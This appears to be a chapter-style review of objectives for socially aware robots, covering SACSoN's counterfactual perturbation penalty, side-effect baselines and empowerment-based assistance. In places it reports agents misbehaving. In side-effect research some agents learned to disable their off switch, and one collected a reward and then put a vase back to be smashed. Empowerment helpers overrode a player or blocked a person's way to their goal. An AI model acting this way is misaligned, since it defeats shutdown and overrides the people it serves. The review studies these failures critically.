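While training the robot's policy, they ran this network twice on each scene. One run used the robot's planned motion. The other used a row of zeros in its place, which means that the robot stops where it is and gives way. Training then penalised the mean squared distance between the two predictions:

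$$J_{\text{cp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert \hat h_i^{\text{stop}} - \hat h_i^{\text{plan}}\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat h_i$ is the person's predicted position at step $i$, and $N$ is 8.

In an example with two steps instead of eight, the network predicts that a woman will walk straight down a corridor if the robot stops. If the robot carries out its plan, the network predicts that she will be 0.3 m from where she would otherwise have been after the first step and 0.5 m after the second. The penalty is the mean of the squared distances, (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17. Squaring makes one large deviation count more than two moderate ones with the same total. Deviations of 0.4 m and 0.4 m would give 0.16, while 0 m and 0.8 m would give 0.32. The formula compares positions at the same moment, so the penalty also rises if she keeps to her line but slows down.

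The researchers trained the policy on recorded data rather than by trial and error. They could calculate how a slight change in each of the robot's velocity commands would change the penalty, and they adjusted the policy to reduce it. The trained policy needs only camera images. It takes in the current view, five earlier ones and a picture of the place the robot should reach, and produces eight velocity commands. The robot carries out the first command and then repeats the process. It does not detect people or predict their paths while it drives.

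### How much the designers set by hand

The full objective has two more parts:

$$J = J_{\text{nav}} + 10\,J_{\text{cp}} + 100\,J_{\text{ps}}$$

Training minimises $J$, a cost, or a reward with its sign reversed. The navigation term $J_{\text{nav}}$ comes from ExAug, an earlier system by some of the same researchers. It covers reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and keeping velocity commands within reasonable limits, and it has two weights of its own. $J_{\text{ps}}$ penalises the robot for entering someone's personal space. Hirose and colleagues set personal space at 0.45 m and the robot's radius at 0.25 m, so the penalty starts when the centres of the robot and the person come within 0.7 m of each other.

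So SACSoN still relies partly on hand design. Its personal-space term is a comfort distance like those engineers write into ordinary navigation rewards. The researchers chose the weights of 10 and 100 by looking at how the robot drove. Most practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey designed their rewards the same way.

The objective also gives the hand-coded term more weight. The woman's detour in the example adds a penalty of 10 × 0.17 = 1.7, and intruding on her personal space by 1.7 cm adds the same penalty. (This assumes the intrusion penalty depends on the robot's closest approach, as the researchers' description suggests. The printed formula uses the smallest intrusion over the eight steps, which would be zero if the robot were outside her personal space at any one of them.) A robot trained on this objective might stay out of people's way mainly because of a fixed distance that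 somebody chose.

### Approaching people to learn how to avoid them

The network's predictions are limited by its experience of people near robots, and a robot that keeps its distance gets little of that experience. Hirose and colleagues therefore trained a second policy to approach people. This policy minimised the navigation cost plus 1.5 times the closest distance between the robot's path and the person's.

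Two robots built on Roomba bases collected data in five office environments in three university buildings. They drove for more than 75 hours on 24 days over four months, covered about 58.7 km and had over 4,000 interactions with people. The approach-seeking policy collected half the data, and a policy without the approach-seeking term collected the rest. In a separate check with five participants, the approach-seeking robot was on average 2.43 m from the person it saw, compared with 2.67 m for the other. If a robot hit something, it backed off by itself, and if it got stuck, it called a remote operator. After five days, with retraining each night on the day's data, the robots needed help 0.18 times per ten minutes, 95.5% less often than at the start.

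The approach-seeking data produced better predictions. A network trained on it had a mean squared error of 0.0084, compared with 0.0099 for one trained on the ordinary data and 0.0147 for one trained only on a standard simulation of pedestrians. The final network, trained on a mixture of real and simulated walks, reached 0.0083. These errors measure how well the network predicted what people did, but the penalty also depends on what the same people would have done if the robot had stopped, which the errors can't measure. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation Robots* (2026) showed participants edited videos in which the robot moved differently, but left the pedestrians' movements unchanged because the researchers could not predict how people would have responded.

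Hirose and colleagues consulted the Committee for Protection of Human Subjects at the University of California, Berkeley, which determined that the study did not meet the federal definition of research with human subjects. This legal classification does not settle whether people at work mind a robot approaching them on purpose, or how much say they should have in it.

The HuRoN dataset has become more widely useful than the objective it was meant to serve. HuRoN is still the longest dataset in the comparison table of *ACME* (2026), at 4,500 minutes against 1,761 for ACME itself, a newer dataset with seven robots. Several teams use HuRoN to train world models, which predict what a robot's camera will see next. *NavWM* (2026) does this, as does *Drift-Resistant Navigation World Model with Anchored Epipolar Guidance* (2026), which used a lower-resolution version because the original images are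 not public.

The robot that collected the HuRoN data actively approached pedestrians, as *Tiresias* (2026) notes. *World Models as Group Actions* (2026) misleadingly recommends HuRoN for its emphasis on socially unobtrusive navigation, which describes the policy that Hirose and colleagues later trained on the data. A robot that learned by copying the driving in HuRoN might well learn to approach people too.

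### What the tests found

Hirose and colleagues ran each of three policies 15 times on a real robot, over distances of 13 to 37.8 m. They asked pedestrians to walk around the robot so that the encounters would be similar for every policy.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Collisions with pedestrians | Collisions with objects | Time in personal space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExAug (no social terms), approach-seeking data | 80% | 20 | 6 | 85.2 s |
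| SACSoN, ordinary data | 67% | 8 | 11 | 84.9 s |
| SACSoN, approach-seeking data | 100% | 1 | 2 | 57.6 s |

Pedestrian collisions fell sharply, from 20 to 1. The number of runs that reached the goal differed by only three out of 15, which could easily be chance. If the reported times are totals across all runs, as the collision counts appear to be, the best policy still spent almost four seconds per run inside someone's personal space.

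Seventeen people from the university, 80% of them students, also walked around the robot under each policy without knowing which one was running. They rated each policy from 0 to 4 on four questions about the robot's social behaviour and smoothness. SACSoN with the approach-seeking data had the highest average on all four.

The experiment can't show that counterfactual perturbation produced these results, because the baseline lacks both social terms. The improvement could come from the counterfactual term, the personal-space term or the two together. The researchers did not report results for a policy with the personal-space term but no counterfactual term, which would have separated the two terms' effects. ExAug, as they describe it, uses only the current image, while SACSoN also uses five earlier ones. If the baseline kept that design, some of SACSoN's advantage could also come from information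 about which way people were moving.

In the middle row of the table, SACSoN had the same objective but ordinary data. It spent as long in people's personal space as the baseline did and reached the goal less often. The researchers describe this policy as conservative and say that it got stuck and collided with people. So the objective did not help much until the robot had good data about how people respond to it.

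### A stopped robot is not an absent robot

Measuring how much a robot disturbs people requires a baseline for undisturbed behaviour. Hirose and colleagues compare the robot's plan with stopping, which they call a simple instance of a more general principle, and they mention an absent robot as another possible baseline. Stopping is a convenient choice because robots recorded all of HuRoN, so the data contain no examples of how people walk without a robot present.

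The choice can reverse which plan scores best. Suppose a robot is in the middle of a corridor and a man is walking towards it. If it stops there, he will step 0.5 m aside to get past. If there were no robot, he would walk straight on. These are invented numbers for a single time step:

| What the robot does | How far he steps aside | Penalty compared with a stopped robot | Penalty compared with no robot |
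|---|---|---|---|
| Stops in the middle | 0.5 m | 0 | 0.25 |
| Drives on down the middle | 0.7 m | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Moves over to the wall | 0.1 m | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Moving to the wall is clearly the best of the three options when the comparison is with an absent robot, but the worst when it is with a stopped robot, because the squared difference penalises the robot for shortening the man's detour just as it would for lengthening it. Hirose and colleagues report that their robot did make space for people in narrow corridors. Other terms presumably outweighed this effect, most likely the personal-space term.

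Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, had already found a way to avoid penalising help. They gave a simulated self-driving car a courtesy term:

$$\text{courtesy penalty} = \max\big(0,\ C_{\text{human}} - C_{\text{human}}^{\text{alt}}\big)$$

Here $C_{\text{human}}$ is the cost to a human driver, such as having to brake, and $C_{\text{human}}^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost the driver could have had in an alternative situation. The car is penalised for making things worse for the driver but not rewarded for making them better. As the researchers increased the weight on this term, the car left a larger gap when it merged in front of someone. Adding the term also brought a model of human driving significantly closer to trajectories recorded in real traffic.

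They tried three alternatives: the robot car is absent, it does everything it can to help the human, or it keeps doing what it was doing before. In most of their scenarios the choice made no difference. But it did when a human driver was turning right and the robot car was coming from the left. With either of the first two alternatives, the robot car slowed down and let the human go first. With the third, the robot car would have kept its speed and the human would have had to wait anyway, so making the human wait didn't count as an effect, and the robot car went first.

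Sun and colleagues assume that the car knows the human's cost function, which covers safety, speed, comfort and distance to the goal. SACSoN needs only predicted paths, but it does not distinguish a welcome change of path from an unwelcome one.

Research on side effects, the unintended changes an agent makes while doing its task, has run into the same problem with baselines. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three of them in small grid worlds:

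- **The starting state.** In a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt, the agent took a dish off the belt so that a customer could not eat it, because eating it would change the world irreversibly.
- **Doing nothing from the start.** An agent that earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, since the vase would have broken without it.
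- **Doing nothing just now.** This compares the agent's latest action with inaction at that step. Combined with a suitable measure of change, it avoided both of these failures.

SACSoN's baseline resembles the last of these, because the comparison starts again from the present at every decision. The robot is therefore never penalised for a position it has already taken up. Once it has driven into a doorway, it is compared with a robot that stops there. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem for a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at the wheel leads to a crash. The crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, so the car would receive no penalty for spilling it.

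They also compared penalising every change with penalising only losses. Penalising every change can hinder desirable ones, as in the corridor. But with the second baseline, several agents penalised only for losses learned to disable their off switch, while the equivalent agents penalised for every change did not.

### Standing still

SACSoN's counterfactual penalty is exactly zero when the robot stops, whatever the person does, because the plan and the baseline are then the same. Only the navigation term gives the robot a reason to move, so the weight of 10 partly determines how much reaching the goal counts relative to not affecting people. The heavily penalised Pepper had a similar incentive to wait instead of greeting people, and it did so.

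In the tests, the robot trained on the better data still reached every goal, and it took a more direct and quicker route than the baseline, by measures that combine success with path length and time. But it mostly encountered one person at a time. In a crowded hospital corridor, almost any movement changes somebody's path, and a robot that stopped there would become an obstacle, which its objective does not account for. The penalty also covers only the next eight steps. The successor to SACSoN made three decisions a second, and at that rate eight steps take less than three seconds, so a queue building up behind a stationary robot would hardly affect the penalty.

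### Groups and people who are not walking

When several people are in view, SACSoN's training considers only the nearest moving person. Two people standing in a doorway talking have no predicted path to disturb, so the counterfactual term does not discourage the robot from driving between them. If two friends are walking side by side, the robot may avoid one by moving into the other's way. Hirose and colleagues acknowledge that the robot needs objectives that account for several people and how they group together, and that HuRoN contains few complex scenes with groups.

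Adding up everyone's deviations would be a start, but it would mean deciding whether ten people who each move 10 cm matter as much as one person who has to move a metre. Squaring the distances makes the one person count ten times as much as the other ten combined. Discomfort also doesn't always change a person's path, so someone who walks straight past the robot with clenched teeth has a deviation of zero.

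### When the robot ought to change what people do

Some robots are meant to change what people do. A robot that warns people about a wet floor should make them walk around it, and a hospital guide robot should get visitors to turn left when they would have turned right. If the warning keeps a person one metre off their predicted path the whole way, SACSoN's counterfactual term gives the robot a penalty of 10, nearly six times the penalty for the woman's detour in the corridor. The same term would penalise the Pepper for a successful handshake.

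Krakovna and colleagues answer this with a task reward large enough to outweigh the penalty. In their example, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette but should not break a vase on its way across a room. The reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through the vase do not justify breaking it. This is sensible, but someone has to write the task reward and decide how to weigh it against the penalty. For each penalty in each grid world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best according to the designer's true preferences, which a robot in an office has no record of.

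Another option is to apply the penalty only to bystanders and not to the person the robot is serving. That would work for a delivery robot but not for the wet-floor robot, which needs to warn bystanders.

### Later work

The direct successor brought back hand-coded rewards. Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *SELFI*, started with a trained SACSoN policy and let the robot continue learning by reinforcement for up to two hours in the place where it would work. They kept SACSoN's objective $J$, now written as a value to maximise, and added a learned correction $\bar Q$:

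$$Q(s,\tau) = J(s,\tau) + \bar Q(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $\tau$ is the planned sequence of actions and $a$ is the first of them. The correction starts small, so the robot at first drives roughly as it learned to with SACSoN, and then learns where the predictions were wrong.

The reward behind this correction is the robot's speed towards its goal, minus 0.3 for a collision or a bumpy floor and 0.1 for coming within a metre of a person. The robot therefore loses three times as much reward for a moment on an uneven floor mat as for a moment too close to somebody. The researchers say they did not tune these values.

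Over five laps in each of three environments, SELFI still cut the average time the robot spent too close to people to 8.0 seconds, from 18.0 for a version of SACSoN that had also received further training. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 0.8 to 0.2, apparently per lap. Twelve people rated the robot on nine questions, and SELFI did significantly better on four of them. The researchers attribute the fall in collisions to the hand-coded penalty from the robot's bumper sensor, which corrected errors in the predictions because the sensor is more accurate than the positions SACSoN had to estimate from images. They also say that the right balance between the old objective and the learned correction cannot be known in advance, so finding it takes some trial and error with real robots.

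The further-trained SACSoN had 0.8 collisions, whereas the original had one collision in 15 runs. The routes and obstacles were different, so this does not show that the robot got worse, but the original result may not hold on other courses.

Another way to try to avoid disturbing people is to imitate them. *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* (Kartal, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) argues that hand-written rewards reduce social behaviour to static criteria. Its robot learns by imitating real pedestrians, using a network that represents how the people around it interact. The method outperformed other data-driven methods in simulation and on a real-world dataset. Imitation needs neither a baseline nor a weight on disturbance, but people may want a robot to behave differently from a person.

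*SocialNav* (2025) combines imitation with reinforcement learning in one large model. It scored 82.5 and 82.9 on two measures of social compliance, against 36.1 and 36.6 for an earlier system, CityWalker, and succeeded in 51 of 60 real-world trials. Social compliance here includes keeping to pavements, so a high score does not necessarily mean the robot left people's paths unchanged.

Local customs are a further complication. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) adapts a trained policy to places where people keep left or keep right. The researchers wrote the custom into the reward themselves. The robot earns a reward only if it reaches its destination while avoiding pedestrians, and passing on the wrong side counts as a failure. A robot with a good enough model of pedestrians might instead learn the custom through counterfactual perturbation,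 since people have to adjust when somebody comes at them on the wrong side.

Many teams also still adjust the numbers in the reward function. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) describes a social-navigation entry whose improvements included raising the penalty for hitting a person from 0.015 to 0.017.

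## Can a robot help a person without knowing the person's goal?

If a robot moves to the wall to let a man past, SACSoN's penalty counts his shorter detour as a disturbance. A robot meant to help people needs an objective that rewards such changes. Usually, the robot works out what the person wants and then helps bring it about. Some researchers have tried to make robots help without knowing the person's goal. They reward the robot for increasing the person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions can affect what happens next, and leave the person to decide how to use it.

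### Guessing the goal

In an assistance game, the standard formal model of help, a robot and a person share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The robot has to infer it from what the person does. A common way to do this is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that scores well.

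The inference needs a model of how people act on their goals. A common one has the same form as Ratner and colleagues' model of reward designers:

$$P(a \mid s, g) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big)$$

A person with goal $g$ in state $s$ is more likely to choose action $a$ if it leads to a higher return $Q_g$. The person nearly always picks the best action when $\beta$ is large and acts at random when $\beta = 0$.

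Suppose a woman is walking towards a fork in a corridor, with a kitchen on the left and a laundry on the right. The robot initially assigns each destination a probability of 0.5. Its model gives her a 0.9 probability of stepping left if she wants the kitchen and 0.1 if she wants the laundry. When she steps left, the probability of the kitchen rises to 0.9, and the robot can start helping. But if she steps left to reach a cupboard that isn't on the robot's list of possible goals, the robot will still assign the kitchen a probability of 0.9, and it may push something in front of the cupboard to clear her way to the kitchen.

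*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) argues that goal inference fails when the list of possible goals is wrong or when people do not act as the model assumes. It also points out that a robot that guesses the goal correctly must still choose how to help. For example, if heavy objects block someone's way down a hallway, the robot could clear a path, or it could pick the person up and carry them to the other end. Both achieve the goal, but many people would presumably object to being carried.

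### Giving the person more options

If a large box blocks the fork, the woman can't enter either branch. She ends up in front of the box whether she steps left or right. Her action therefore doesn't help predict her next position, and the mutual information between the two is 0 bits. Once the robot moves the box, her two actions lead to different places, and the mutual information is 1 bit if she takes each branch half the time. A robot rewarded for her empowerment will move the box without needing to know whether she wants the kitchen or the laundry.

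For $n$ actions in a row, the definition is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\ S_n \mid s)$$

where $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the person's next actions, $S_n$ is the state that follows them, and the maximum covers every possible way of choosing the actions. If each action has a certain result, empowerment is simply the logarithm to base 2 of the number of different states the person can reach. Access to four rooms gives 2 bits, and access to eight gives 3.

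Opening more doors does not always increase a person's empowerment. Du and colleagues describe a robot that controls four doors, A to D, and a person who wants to go through C. A robot that guesses the person's goal wrongly opens only B, but one that increases the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D as well would not increase empowerment further, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

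### From organisms to robots

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to measure an agent's control over its surroundings. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they proposed it as a general guide for when an organism has no more specific drive to follow. They argue that sugar, status and money all give an organism more options. A bacterium in a sugary spot lives longer and can get to more places, a chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates, and a person with money can do more things.

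The paper's definition of empowerment ignores what the agent actually does. The paper compares this to removing an agent's controller and studying the empty shell that remains. The definition also counts only effects that the agent can perceive through its own sensors. A robot can't access what someone else perceives, so later methods for measuring another's empowerment use the state of the world instead.

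Empowerment can produce useful behaviour without a specified task. Klyubin and colleagues applied it to a standard control problem, a cart with a pole hinged on top. Engineers normally specify that the pole should stay upright, but Klyubin and colleagues used only empowerment. Du and colleagues show that in a similar system, a pendulum, empowerment over a long horizon is highest when the pendulum points straight up, presumably because a small push can then send it either way.

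In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed using the idea for robots around people, as a replacement for Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. As Du and colleagues describe this line of work, the robot would protect the person's empowerment, its own empowerment and the person's influence over it, which roughly match Asimov's rules about not harming people, self-preservation and obedience. The proposal was conceptual, and Du and colleagues set out to test the part about the person's empowerment, eventually with real users.

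### Estimating empowerment from random moves

AvE adds the person's empowerment to an ordinary reward:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The original reward covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions. The designer has to choose the weight $c_{\text{emp}}$, so the weight problem from the corridor also arises here.

Computing empowerment exactly takes too long for a robot that learns while a person is using it, so Du and colleagues use a proxy. From the current state, their program simulates several sequences of random actions and takes the variance of the states where they end. A large variance means that the actions could lead to very different states.

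But variance measures how far apart the end states are, not how many there are. If a person can reach either of two rooms 10 m apart, the variance is 25 m² and the empowerment is 1 bit. With eight rooms spaced a metre apart along a corridor, the variance is only 5.25 m² but the empowerment is 3 bits. The proxy also assumes equal noise everywhere, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. An icy patch of floor would spread out the end states without giving anyone more control.

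They first tested the idea in a small grid world. A simulated person headed straight for a goal but could not move the heavy blocks in the way. A helper could move them but did not know the goal. The table shows results from 100 trials in which four blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid. The averages leave out trials in which the person never reached the goal.

| What the helper used | Reached the goal | Average steps |
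|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, right one missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Variance proxy | 100% | 6.71 |
| Knowledge of the true goal | 100% | 1.91 |

With a short and correct list, goal inference was clearly better. The person always arrived and took about half as many steps as with empowerment. Goal inference failed when the helper put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block and made no more moves that could correct the helper's mistake, so both were stuck. When the person started in a corner instead of the middle of the grid, even the worst version of goal inference succeeded 90% of the time. A version that changed its guess more readily might do better in the middle too, for example by treating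 a long wait next to a block as a clue.

### Twenty people and a lunar lander

The test with real users was a computer game in which a player tries to land a spacecraft between two flags using one main thruster and two side thrusters. Most people find it very difficult. A learning copilot could override the player's commands. It earned reward for landing in the right place, but it wasn't given that location and had to infer it from the player's last 20 actions. One version also received the variance proxy as a bonus reward, computed from ten random simulations at each state.

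Twenty people played 25 practice games and then 50 games with each copilot, in varying order, without knowing how the copilots differed. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment bonus and 17% without it ($p < 0.0001$). The bonus also helped most simulated pilots. It raised the success rate from 8.5% to 30.7% for a pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time. It made no real difference for a pilot that was slow to change its actions.

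Doubling the success rate in a hard game is a substantial result, but it doesn't show that the players had more control, because the copilot and the player steered the same craft and the bonus depended on how many ways the craft could go, regardless of who was steering. Players rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for the seven questions asked. The only significant survey result was that players found the copilot made parts of the game easier. Their comments suggest that the copilot kept the craft steadier but took away some of their control over the side thrusters.

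The copilot also kept its reward for landing, so the experiment tested empowerment as an addition to a task reward. Du and colleagues tried weights on empowerment from 0.00001 to 10 and used 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered in the air, because a craft that has landed can't go anywhere.

### Counting choices by watching

AvE needs a simulator to try out the random actions. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) proposed three measures of choice that a helper can estimate by watching another agent, called the leader. They are the number of states the leader can reach within a set number of steps, the entropy of those states, and the entropy of the leader's next action. The entropy of the states equals empowerment if the result of each action is certain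 and empowerment is calculated for the leader's usual behaviour instead of as a maximum over all ways of choosing actions.

Franzmeyer and colleagues base their argument for giving others more choice on theoretical work by Turner and colleagues. For most possible reward functions, the best policy tends to keep more options open, so somebody who increases your options will probably help you even without knowing your goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that this holds on average but is not guaranteed for any particular goal.

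In their simulations, a helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open for the leader. In a chasing game, three helpers protected the leader better when they were rewarded for giving it more choice than when they shared its reward. The researchers suggest this is because choice gives feedback at every step, while the leader's reward for not being caught is sparse. But for the more complex games, they calculated choice directly from the leader's policy, which no robot has for a real person.

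### Measuring the control people actually use

Empowerment counts what a person could do, including things they would never do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead measure effective empowerment, the influence of the actions that the person actually takes:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H;\ s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

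Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the person's and robot's policies, $a_t^H$ is the person's action at step $t$, and $s^+$ is the state at a randomly chosen later moment, with nearer moments more likely. Because the formula adds up information over time, the robot also gets credit for bringing the person into situations where they will have influence later.

At the open fork, the woman's empowerment is always 1 bit. If she turns left nine times in ten, her effective empowerment for that one choice is 0.47 bits. If she always turns left, it is zero, the same as with the box in the way. So a robot that can predict her choice with certainty has no reason to move the box for her. This is an odd property for a measure of help, though it matters less when the robot does not know what she wants today, because her choice is then uncertain to the robot.

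Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), estimates this quantity with three learned representations. Each one turns its input into a list of numbers:

- $\phi(s, a^R, a^H)$ represents the current state, the robot's action and the person's action.
- $\phi'(s, a^R)$ represents the same situation without the person's action.
- $\psi(s^+)$ represents a later state.

Training is a matching exercise. The program takes $N$ recorded moments and, for each, a state that followed some time later. It then adjusts the representations so that true pairs get a high score and mismatched pairs a low one. The score is the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If $x_i$ represents a moment and $y_i$ the state that followed it, training maximises

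$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_i^\top y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top y_i}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the correct later state for a given moment, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the correct moment for a given later state. The program does this for $\phi$ and $\phi'$ at once, matching both with $\psi$. This is a contrastive loss, which teaches the representations by contrast with wrong answers, but with its sign reversed.

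After ideal training, the inner product of $\phi$ and $\psi$ tells how much more likely a later state is after these particular actions than it is in general, on a logarithmic scale. The inner product of $\phi'$ and $\psi$ tells the same without the person's action. The difference between them is the robot's reward:

$$r = \big(\phi(s,a^R,a^H) - \phi'(s,a^R)\big)^\top \psi(s^+) \approx \log\frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)}$$

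apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Say the box is gone, the woman turns left half the time, and this time she ends up in the kitchen. That result had probability 1 given her left turn and 0.5 without knowing it, so the reward is $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit. If the box is still there, she ends up in front of it with probability 1 either way, and the reward is zero. Averaged over many such moments, the reward equals the mutual information.

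The robot then learns a policy for this reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. A version that considered only the immediate reward did far worse than the standard version, which also counted future rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9.

Myers and colleagues also give a geometric explanation that is wrong for the quantity they use. Each action leads to its own distribution of future states, which lies some distance from the average distribution. Mutual information is the average of these distances, weighted by how often the person takes each action. The explanation equates mutual information with the largest distance, which is correct only if the person chooses actions with the probabilities that maximise mutual information, as in ordinary empowerment. For the woman who turns left nine times in ten, the distances are 0.15 bits for left and 3.32 for right, so the average is 0.47, about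 a seventh of the largest. The error doesn't affect the algorithm, because its reward uses the average.

### Does more influence mean more reward?

The paper's main theorem connects effective empowerment with how well the person does. For a discount factor $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H,\pi_R)} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where $J$ is the reward the person can expect on average over all the goals they might have, $\beta$ is how reliably they choose better actions, and $e$ is about 2.718. According to Myers and colleagues, this is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward.

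The theorem gives a lower bound on the person's reward, and the robot can raise this bound without raising the reward. With $\beta = 1$, an increase in effective empowerment from 0.02 to 0.08 would raise the bound from 0.38 to 0.77, but the person's actual reward could fall from 0.9 to 0.8. With $\beta = 10$, the same increase raises the bound only from 0.04 to 0.08, so the guarantee is weakest for people who reliably pursue what they want.

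Its assumptions are also hard to meet in a real building:

- **Goals are spread uniformly.** The theorem treats the person as equally likely to care about any state of the world. People in a kitchen care about a few things, such as whether the soup is ready, and hardly at all about most arrangements of the onions. Myers and colleagues say that other distributions of goals would need a correction term.
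- **Every state stays reachable.** Given enough time, the person must be able to get from any state to any other. This excludes broken vases and many injuries, which are the kinds of event that a robot near people most needs to avoid.
- **The horizon is very long.** The proof takes $\gamma$ towards 1. In that limit, a person's present action is informative about the distant future only because both reflect the person's goal, so a box that holds someone up for ten minutes hardly counts. The experiments used 0.9, which looks only about ten steps ahead on average.

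One step of the proof also looks unsound. For rewards between 0 and 1, it limits the information that an action gives about the person's goal to $(\beta R/e)^2$, where $R$ is the expected reward. In a choice between two actions, one is worth 1 and the other 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. If $\beta = 1$, the person picks the good one 73% of the time. In natural logarithms, the action then gives 0.11 units of information, but the limit is 0.07. This example has a short horizon, so the theorem may still be true, but the proof does not rule out the same problem with a long horizon.

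### Blocks and kitchens

The case for ESR therefore rests mostly on its experiments. Myers and colleagues first tested it in a version of Du and colleagues' grid world. With two blocks, ESR and AvE ended up with similar rewards, but AvE learned faster. With five, seven and ten blocks, ESR did significantly better, while AvE did worse than a helper that moved at random. Two methods that tried to infer the person's goal or reward also failed on all but the easiest version.

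They then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A simulated person prepared dishes while the assistant moved ingredients and plates around. The scores are the rewards each pair earned:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

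ESR scored highest in every kitchen. In Cramped Room, however, an assistant that moved at random scored 69.3, far more than reward inference and more than 13 times as much as AvE, so both methods must have been getting in the cook's way. ESR's advantage over the random assistant was 32% in Cramped Room and 21% in Asymmetric Advantages, which is useful but much smaller than its advantage over AvE. The comparison is also weak evidence about goal inference as a whole, because it covers only one method of inferring rewards, and that method was no better than random in two of the three kitchens.

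In Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant learned to wait for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then add one itself, although another pot was nearly full. A human colleague might well have filled that pot first. Myers and colleagues explain that the assistant was following the cook's lead to increase the effect of the cook's action, which is what its objective favours.

These experiments used only simulated people, which the researchers list as a limitation. ESR must also observe each action the person takes, which is simple in a game but not in a room where somebody might be reaching for a cup or just stretching. The assistant learns by trial and error alongside the person, who would have to put up with its early attempts.

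### A test with programmers

Some of the same researchers have since tested a related method with people, using a coding assistant instead of a robot. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to complete only the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. For each training example, a copy of the model without this training estimated how likely the programmer's next words were. The assistant learned to suggest the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. The reasoning is that predictable typing gives a person little influence over the result, so the assistant may as well do it.

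Eighteen programmers worked for 15 minutes with the empowerment assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained version whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Of the programmers, 78% said they preferred the empowerment assistant ($p = 0.015$). They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

People rejected more than nine out of ten suggestions from each assistant, so the one that made fewer was bound to be less annoying. The empowerment version made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with about 333 for the other version, and the empowerment version's suggestions were roughly half as long. Ellis and colleagues attribute the fewer, shorter suggestions to the objective, but we can't tell from the study whether people would have liked any equally quiet assistant just as much. Still,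 the result suggests that people value help that stops before making decisions for them. A robot could apply the same idea by fetching the plates someone always uses and letting them choose what to have for dinner.

### People who want fewer options

The main objection to empowerment is that people often want to commit to one option and close off others. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that tries to stop them from having children. Similarly, a man who locks his front door at night has fewer places he can go, but he doesn't want a robot to unlock it.

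In simulation, helpers that tried to keep a person's options open have blocked what the person wanted. The copilot hovered in the air and prevented the landing its player wanted. In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' tests, the leader's apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. With some settings, the helper stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader would have had few places to go from inside the corridor.

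Franzmeyer and colleagues reply that a longer horizon and a higher discount factor prevent this failure. With those settings, their helper stayed out of the way. But when they ran AvE on the same problem, it left the corridor open with a one-step horizon and blocked it with a horizon of 3 or 12 steps. A longer horizon therefore doesn't reliably help, and somebody still has to choose the horizon without knowing which commitments people will want to make.

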